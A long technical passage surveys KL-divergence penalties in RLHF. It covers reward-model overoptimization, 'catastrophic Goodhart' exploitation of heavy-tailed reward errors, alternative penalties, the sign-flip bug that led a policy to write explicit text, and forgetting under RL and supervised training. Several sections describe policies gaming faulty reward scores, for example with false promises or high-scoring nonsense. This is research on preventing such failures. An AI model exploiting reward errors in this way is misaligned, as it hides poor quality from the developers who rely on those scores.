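These results suggest that distance matters, but they don't show that penalizing it is a good way to control the errors. Gao and colleagues tested this by running PPO with different penalty coefficients, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each.

At any given divergence, the penalty did not change the gold score but raised the proxy score, so it widened the gap between the score developers see and the quality they want. Its only useful effect was to make the policy settle earlier, at a smaller divergence. Gao and colleagues compare this to stopping training early and warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

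Stopping early helps if the policy would otherwise train past the point where its gold score peaks. Without a gold score, nobody can locate that point, so choosing β requires the same guesswork as choosing when to stop.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) ran a similar test in *Correlated Proxies*, using a large reward model for the true score and a smaller one for the training reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from the original model's 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The penalty therefore prevented the large loss, but the model improved by less than half a point. The 16.81 is the median of five runs with whichever of several penalty coefficients gave the best true score, and a developer wouldn't have the true score to choose by. The result also fits the early-stopping account, since an unpenalized run might have done well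 if it had ended sooner.

PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement away from each sampling model, and so from the original. Gao and colleagues report that this seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

An amount of KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. PPO used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, and also more before it overoptimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked higher. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter the policy's behavior a lot while adding very little divergence.

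All of these experiments measure errors relative to the gold model. If people rate the wrong thing, the gold score can't reveal it.

### A safe distance depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain $M$ comparisons and the policy may move $K$ nats, then

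$$\text{true gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt, a crude measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The first limit is the ceiling from the normal distribution. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt, and nobody can do better than pick the best of those.

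Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further can't raise the limit, but it can still exploit errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise that threshold by at most 2.3 nats. On this account, no single β or KL target can suit every project, because the useful distance depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two formulas, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Lines in $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only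 80.3% and 57.1%, so the slow growth is well supported.

The theory also assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses that weren't compared, so it leaves out the generalization that makes neural reward models useful. The experiments used no human judges and never trained a policy. One version reweighted sampled responses by their scores, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty, and the results were similar.

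### Errors within easy reach

The limit on how much rating error can be exploited was derived for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues show that no similar limit holds for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rarer than ordinary ones but not exponentially rarer.

Suppose nearly all responses score about 0, and a few worthless ones have a huge score $t$. A policy can gain 10 points on average by writing such responses in a share $10/t$ of its answers. The KL divergence depends on how rare they were under the reference model:

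| Score t | Share of the policy's answers | KL if the original probability was t⁻³ | KL if it was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

The third column shows the case where the score has a heavy tail, and the fourth shows the case where it has a light one. In the last row of the heavy-tailed case, the policy answers as the original model would 9,999 times out of 10,000. Its average score still rises by 10 points, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is about 0.0002 points. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any heavy-tailed score, so a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence without giving better answers. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes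 a target.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the reward model. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and others written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for high-scoring nonsense with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of about 0.33, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of −1,340. Writing it in 1% of answers would move the policy 13 nats from the Llama model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the result may not hold for other reward models.

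PPO would also have trouble finding the worst cases, because it can directly reinforce only the responses it samples. A run of 2 million responses will almost never include one that had a one-in-a-trillion probability under the original model.

Light tails alone don't make the penalty sufficient, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens if rating errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They suggest that the errors were not independent of quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where quality fell.

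A simple case shows how a reward model's errors can do harm when their size depends on the quality of the response. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses within one standard deviation of the average, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. A score of 6 can come from a response of quality 6, or from a middling response of quality 1 with an error of 5. The second is far more common, because an error of 5 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero, while a quality of 6 is 6 standard deviations above average. Selecting more strongly for high scores therefore yields middling responses with large positive errors.

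Errors can also be close to the original model without being extreme, like the false promise in the plant example, which needed only 3 nats.

### Measuring distance differently

If KL divergence charges too little for making rare responses common, a steeper charge might help. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right]$$

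The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence but gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls towards zero down the table, while the chi-squared divergence grows from about 10,000 to 10 million.

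Their argument for it starts from the correlation $r$ between the training reward and the true one, measured on the original model's behavior. If we express both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality and the chi-squared divergence from the original model is 1, any gain in ratings above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. The KL penalty that RLHF uses gives no such guarantee. But a developer has to know the correlation to use the chi-squared guarantee, and estimating that correlation takes trustworthy ratings.

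In the language-model test, the chi-squared penalty reached a true score of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. This gap is smaller than the spread between KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that the chi-squared penalty produces better answers. The chi-squared results varied less from run to run and stayed good over a wider range of coefficients.

### Fluent text can be bad text

A steeper KL penalty still measures only how unusual a response is, which has little to do with whether it is good. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when they reorganized their code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That reversal alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. With both signs reversed, the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language.

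The likely explanation is that the first reversal applied to the whole training reward, including the penalty, and the second cancelled it for the penalty alone. The effective training reward would then have been

$$-\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]-r(x,y)$$

Training now pushed the policy toward the lowest ratings it could get while staying close to the original model. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only after the run had finished. They suggest giving labelers a way to halt training, like the cord that workers at Toyota can pull to stop the production line.

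The bug cleanly tests what the penalty contributes. The text was fluent, as intended, but as bad as the policy could make it. The reference model had learned from the web and from books, so it could already write such passages. Under any measure of distance from that model, text it often writes counts as safe, even when it is bad.

A related worry is that in longer tasks the penalty keeps sentences natural but doesn't keep plans sensible. Suppose an agent chooses between two doses of a drug 300 times, and the original model chooses each dose half the time. A policy that chooses the lower dose 60% of the time diverges from the original model by only 0.02 nats per decision, and no single choice looks odd. Over the whole task, though, it gives the lower dose about 180 times instead of 150, and the original model would give it at least that often only about once in 3,000 attempts. The total divergence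 is 6 nats, the same as the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for a 24-token continuation.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the original in each decision, giving slightly less insulin, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They therefore tried penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each situation, as well as the usual changes in its choices. In thousands of points, the true scores were:

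| Training | True score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | −72.6 |
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 |
| KL penalty on situations and choices reached | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices reached | −47.6 |

The usual penalty prevented disaster but didn't improve the policy. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, so this criticism doesn't apply to the original form of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues expect it to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

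### A wrong score in a smaller space

The penalty does not change the reward model's scores. If the reward model ranks a bad answer above a good one and the reference model writes both equally often, the best policy writes the bad answer more often at every value of β. A stronger penalty weakens this preference, but it weakens correct preferences just as much.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that methods that keep the policy near a reference restrict the search but still optimize the same faulty score, and may suppress real improvements too. They propose allowing for errors in the score directly. Their method considers every set of scores within a total distance δ of the reward model's. For each set, the regret is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for those scores.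 Training tries to minimize the largest regret across these sets.

Suppose three responses score 3, 2.5 and 2, and δ is 1. A policy that simply maximizes the score always writes the first. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret writes the first 75% of the time and the second 25%, because a one-point error could easily make the second the better choice. As δ grows, this policy spreads its probability more evenly, approaching equal probability for every response. In training, the method adds a bonus to the reward in GRPO and uses no KL penalty in the objective.

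On their benchmark, the gold score peaked during training at 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with ordinary GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the worst possible score instead of the worst regret, reached only 0.79. The gold score again came from a reward model.

The method handles uncertainty better, but it doesn't identify which scores are wrong. If the second response in the example is harmful and the reward model has overrated it, the hedged policy writes it a quarter of the time, while the trusting policy never does. One version of Wang and colleagues' method also still uses distance from the original model. It sets how much error to allow for based on the KL divergence, on the reasonable assumption that scores become less reliable as the policy moves away.

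### Retraining the reward model

Defenders of the penalty can reply that it only has to keep the policy near familiar text until researchers retrain the reward model on people's ratings of the policy's new responses. This addresses the objection about wrong scores, since the new ratings can correct an error that the policy has begun to exploit.

For their summaries, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before PPO began and 19 more times during the run, each time starting again from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. They compared this with training a reward model on the same number of labels, all for the original model's summaries. People preferred the summaries produced with retraining for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. For the style tasks, retraining made no clear difference.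 Each comparison rests on very few training runs, and the judges shared the habits of the labelers who rewarded copying. Retraining brings the reward model closer to its raters' judgments, including the faulty ones.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repeated retraining could achieve. If the policy covers the total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and the gains add up, the final gold score is higher by $b\,d\log k$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.40$, a single round to 20 nats reaches 1.79, and splitting the same total distance into two rounds reaches 3.03. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good on its own starting point as the first was, which they didn't test. Retraining also can't remove the part of the error that behaves like independent noise, because the formula accounts for that part in $a$.

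After several rounds of retraining, the reward model's newest data come from recent versions of the policy, but the usual penalty still measures distance from the frozen original. If the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on, the reference model should be updated as those data change. Xu, Fu and colleagues took a step in that direction by using a slowly updated reference model, though not as part of a retraining scheme.

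Because continuous retraining made careless labeling hard to catch, Ziegler and colleagues recommend working in batches. Researchers would collect comparisons, train the reward model, and freeze it while PPO runs, then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat. Aouad and colleagues derived their limit for the case where researchers choose all the pairs without any knowledge of which responses are good, so it doesn't indicate how many comparisons each batch would need. Their paper lists data collection that adapts to earlier results as an open question.

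## Training with and without the penalty: how far models move and what they forget

Keeping the policy near the original model can protect against faulty ratings and preserve what the model can already do. PPO on customers' prompts gives little or no reward for translating French or reading a passage closely, so the policy can lose those skills while its scores rise.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues used a KL penalty with β = 0.02, and their PPO models still got worse at several standard language tests. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

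| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. On the first three tests, the PPO model scored well below the supervised model. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a different supervised model, which had made 2 passes over the demonstrations instead of 16 and had also trained on some pretraining text.

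Part of the loss may come from a change of style. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A full sentence containing those words is correct, but its F1 can easily be below 0.5 because most of its words don't appear in the expected answer. HellaSwag avoids this problem because the software only compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made endings. The PPO model was 3.2 points below GPT-3 on HellaSwag, compared with 17.8 on SQuADv2.

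Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, and worry that they give people a reason to prefer models that are more capable but less aligned. Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during PPO, which adds a third term to the objective:

$$J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\bigl[\log\pi(z)\bigr]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. The symbol $z$ stands for a random passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of the new term. Each training step adds this term's gradient, the same one as in ordinary pretraining, to PPO's gradient. Ouyang and colleagues set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated. They call the method PPO-ptx.

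The extra text recovered all the lost performance on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and most of it on DROP and translation. But the reward model's scores fell as γ rose, and the 175-billion-parameter model trained with the extra text gave true and informative answers to 68.9% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 75.2% for PPO alone and 25.1% for GPT-3.

### Why a larger penalty was not enough

Ouyang and colleagues found that raising β, a simpler remedy, never fully restored performance on SQuADv2 and DROP and sharply lowered the reward model's scores. They tested values as high as 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, and measured distance from the pretrained GPT-3 instead of the supervised model.

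This is probably because the penalty covers only the training prompts. If customers rarely ask for translations, a change in how the policy translates adds almost nothing to the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text.

Training on pretraining data also penalizes divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. As Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture for his textbook, training on fixed text minimizes the KL divergence with the data's distribution as the first argument, which is large whenever the model gives a very low probability to something the data contain. The RLHF penalty penalizes this kind of loss only weakly. Ouyang and colleagues credit the pretraining data for the recovery, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the KL direction.

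### Reinforcement learning with no penalty at all

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained without the explicit penalty and found very little forgetting, which suggests that the penalty isn't what preserves old skills.

The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained some with GRPO, using a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, and others with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they varied the settings across dozens of models per method and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks.

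As the reinforcement-learning models improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning performed similarly on the new task but lost much more of their old skills. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

This conflicts with the InstructGPT results less than it may seem to. InstructGPT's PPO models also lost little on HellaSwag, which is in both sets of tests. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test reading comprehension or translation, where InstructGPT lost most.

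They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. For this they used a small network that could be trained to the end many times. It had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and any digit label with the right parity counted as correct. They trained it further on the digits alone and checked how well it still recognized clothing. These are the shares of the variation in forgetting that each measurement explained:

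| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first (as in the RLHF penalty) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Size of weight changes, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of changes in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Researchers can measure the output distributions using only prompts from the new task, without any old data. For the language models, the KL divergence with the original model as the first argument explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, but the language-model test is also less controlled.

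The researchers also tested directly whether KL divergence causes forgetting, since the two could be correlated without one causing the other. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest divergence from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another run, supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The outputs the network learned to produce therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

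Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might keep the divergence small: it learns from the model's own responses, and it makes wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested each feature without the other on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. A method that also made wrong answers less likely, but took all its answers from elsewhere, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that learning from the model's own responses keeps the divergence small.

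### How sampling keeps the policy close

Suppose the original model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of attempts, with a diagram in 10%, and by a third method in 0.1%. Its other attempts are wrong. A policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, is always right and is 1.2 nats from the original model. A policy trained to imitate a textbook that always uses the third method is also always right, but is 6.9 nats away.

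Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that are always right. This policy is the original model conditioned on being correct, so in this ideal case, sampling alone leads to the same policy that a weak penalty would.

However, training with small, exact gradient steps doesn't find the closest policy if each method has its own logit. Each logit then changes in proportion to that method's current probability, so the logit for algebra rises faster than the logit for diagrams. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the odds of algebra over diagrams have risen from 2:1 to about 14:1. The policy is then 1.35 nats from the original, while a policy with the same accuracy and the original odds would be 1.14 nats away. Plain gradient steps still end up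 much closer than the textbook does.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a related explanation using a simple model that outputs one token. Supervised training can make this model forget even when every demonstration is correct, because the model also learns the demonstrations' style, which can disrupt answers learned on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this source of forgetting if all the correct tokens in a class start out equally likely and the gradients are exact. In the algebra example, the correct methods start out with unequal probabilities, and the difference grows.

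Reinforcement learning does not make a model forget more than supervised training does, even though it concentrates probability on responses that score well, while supervised training spreads it over everything in the data. Lambert argues that we would expect this concentration to cause more forgetting if the policy had a single peak, but a language model has many, and raising one need not flatten the others. The data in supervised fine-tuning also come from the new task, so spreading probability over them does not protect an old one.

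### Few weights or many?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% to 30% of the parameters changed in ten language models trained with seven algorithms, including PPO. This looks like another sign that reinforcement learning changes models only slightly. Nothing in the training explicitly encouraged it to change so few parameters. The changed parameters were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and runs with different data or random seeds changed many of the same ones.

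Shenfeld and colleagues trace this sparsity, in their own runs, to rounding. They stored each parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes an update of 0.00001 to a parameter of that size. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed the same.

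Reinforcement learning does make small updates, since larger ones would not have been lost to rounding. But the number of unchanged parameters depends on the number format, and it is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten. The earlier finding that most next-token probabilities hardly change is more direct evidence that training alters few of the model's choices, at least on the kind of problems used for training.

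### The penalty and variety

Whether the penalty helps or hurts variety becomes clearer if we split it into two parts:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The first part therefore rewards variety, while the second rewards responses that are probable under the reference model.

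In the algebra example, the best policy under the penalty keeps the 2-to-1 odds between algebra and diagrams at every value of β. The penalty therefore counteracts the drift toward algebra that plain gradient steps produce. But it also keeps the third method 200 times rarer than algebra, which GX-Chen and colleagues object to.

When a learned reward model gives responses slightly different scores, the penalty protects variety less well at the usual values of β. Right-or-wrong scores often tie, so the penalty should preserve variety better on tasks scored this way. But developers most often leave the penalty out on these tasks, where Yue and colleagues found that models lost rarer solutions.

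### Evidence that distance is not the whole explanation

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that reinforcement learning naturally avoids forgetting. They argue that earlier tests were too easy. One used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model had probably been pretrained on similar material and could retain it easily.

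One study trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. Both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks. Adding GRPO's usual KL penalty didn't prevent it, and made the models worse at learning the new tasks.

Their explanation is the same one that fits InstructGPT: the penalty uses prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on what happens on old ones. They prove a limit on the loss for an old task whose rewards vary by at most $B$:

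$$\text{change in average reward}\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the divergence over a whole response, measured on the old task's prompts and on responses from the model before the new training. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and this divergence is 0.05 nats, average reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.16. At 2 nats or more, the limit is at least 1, which is no help because rewards in this range can't fall by more than 1 anyway. Divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar enough.

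Shenfeld and colleagues found that divergence on the new task predicted forgetting, but they trained on one new task at a time and tested on general benchmarks. Luo and colleagues used a sequence of tasks, which is harder because newly learned skills may be easier to lose than those from pretraining. The two results therefore differ mainly in the range of settings where divergence predicts forgetting.

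Luo and colleagues report that their method reduces forgetting at three model sizes without needing the old data. After each task, it marks the parameters that moved most, and later training penalizes further movement in them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the overall size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly, but Luo and colleagues' method restrains only the weights that probably mattered for earlier tasks.

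*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also questions whether distance explains forgetting. It compares training runs by the maximum mean discrepancy, a different measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. Two runs moved the model almost the same distance, 0.01093 and 0.01092. The first, a deliberately harsh supervised run, kept 82.6% of the model's earlier performance. The second, which trained the model by comparing its own responses with a teacher's probabilities, kept 95.2%.

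A reinforcement-learning run moved the model about as far and made it forget even less, although the model also learned little, improving from 44.8% to 47.2% on GSM8K. The experiment was small, and a different measure of distance might have shown a difference between the runs. It still supports the finding that training on the model's own text matters.

An RLHF model can also lose what RLHF taught it when it is fine-tuned on later tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured safety and helpfulness scores after such fine-tuning. Both fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew, though larger models lost less.

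### The case for leaving the penalty out

The case for dropping the KL penalty is strongest for tasks with checkable answers, where a program that checks them is harder to exploit than a learned score. Luo and colleagues note that DAPO and GSPO, two successors to GRPO, removed the penalty to improve learning. Without it, developers can also avoid storing and running a reference model.

Lambert describes the same choice in 2026 recipes for agents that use tools. The developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. The recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty and no reference model. Lambert and his coauthors measured the penalty's effect on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

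Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily move the policy far from the original model. Lambert shows a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with GRPO on about a million responses without the penalty (β = 0). The measured divergence from the original model rose at first and then fluctuated, while the reward kept rising. This is only one run, so it may not be typical.

With a learned score, the evidence is thinner. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, in this case about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model has. A group of language models then compared the results with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions:

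| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 37.0% |
| PPO, ordinary KL penalty | 46.7% |
| PPO, no penalty | 48.2% |
| PPO, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 49.8% |

The Jensen–Shannon penalty compares both the trained model and the original with the average of the two. Removing the KL penalty slightly improved the result, but replacing it with the Jensen–Shannon penalty improved it more, so the experiment doesn't count against penalties in general.

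Sun and colleagues suspect that LoRA itself kept the model close to the original. PPO usually made answers less factual, and LoRA largely prevented this. They didn't have the hardware to test their explanation by training all the weights without a penalty. The runs were also short, at 100 steps, and used β = 0.02. One of their alternatives subtracted the K3 estimate from the reward. This placement made training collapse in Shah and colleagues' tests but reached 49.0% here, which suggests that the penalty had little influence at this strength.

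Wang and colleagues use no KL penalty, but their method allows for errors in the learned score. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the true score dropped without a penalty. Both support replacing the penalty with another safeguard rather than trusting the reward model completely.

### Keeping a penalty but moving the reference

A fixed reference model also limits good changes, and the limit matters more as training goes on. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that clipping and the penalty increasingly conflict. The sampling model is almost the same as the original early in training but later moves far from it, so fewer policies are close to both.

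Their alternative uses two KL penalties, one for distance from the original model $\pi_0$ and one for distance from the sampling model $\pi_t$, with weights α and 1 − α. Together these equal a single penalty for distance from a mixture of the two:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

As the sampling model improves, the mixture changes too. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a language-model judge preferred the new version (with clipping) to the original model 90.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. In a direct comparison, the new version beat standard PPO 60.4% of the time.

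The mixture doesn't remove the pull of the original model. If every round reached its best policy and the process settled, the policy would equal the sampling model, and solving for it gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/(\alpha\beta)}$$

This is the ordinary optimum with αβ in place of β. With α = 0.5, the policy eventually moves as far as it would under half the penalty. Part of the gain could therefore come from a weaker penalty. But He and colleagues also report higher reward at the same KL divergence, which changing β alone wouldn't explain if PPO reached its optimum each time. PPO may find good policies more easily when each round's target is close.

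Developers can also replace the reference model outright from time to time. Suppose training reaches the best policy for a given β, and this policy becomes the new reference for another stage with the same reward model. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ stages the result is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the plant example, four stages at β = 4 give the same policy as one stage at β = 1. Sixteen stages give the policy for β = 0.25, which makes the false promise 63% of the time. No single stage changes the policy much, but after all sixteen it exploits the faulty score as much as a policy trained once with a weak penalty. Resets are safer if developers also retrain the reward model, or if a program can check the answers.

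### What decides the choice

Recent work leads He and colleagues to conclude that whether to stay near a reference model depends on the task, and most of all on where the score comes from. Training on a learned reward model needs some limit, whether a penalty, an early stop or a correction to the scores. A reliable program that checks answers stays accurate as the policy moves, so a penalty that limits learning is harder to justify there.

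The penalty matters more in longer runs. InstructGPT's PPO stage used 256,000 responses, in 500 rounds of 512. In a short run with small updates, the policy may stay close to the original model without a penalty, because it learns only from its own responses. Over thousands of rounds, this no longer limits how far it moves from the original, because the policy writing the responses has moved too.

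In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, the penalty did little to preserve skills outside the training prompts, so removing it may do those skills little harm. The methods that did help acted on those skills more directly, by training on pretraining text or by protecting the weights that earlier tasks had changed.

Lambert reports that developers training agents now focus more on staying near the model that generated the responses than on staying near the original model. The generating and training programs can assign different probabilities to the same token, and this mismatch grows when tasks exceed 20 turns or the policy is updated while a response is still in progress. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks ran past 10 turns, but these instabilities didn't appear below 5 turns. Training for GLM-5 and Kimi ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too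 much between the two programs, which limits how far the model moves from the one that generated the text. Open Instruct's code still includes a fixed KL penalty relative to the original model, with β = 0.05.
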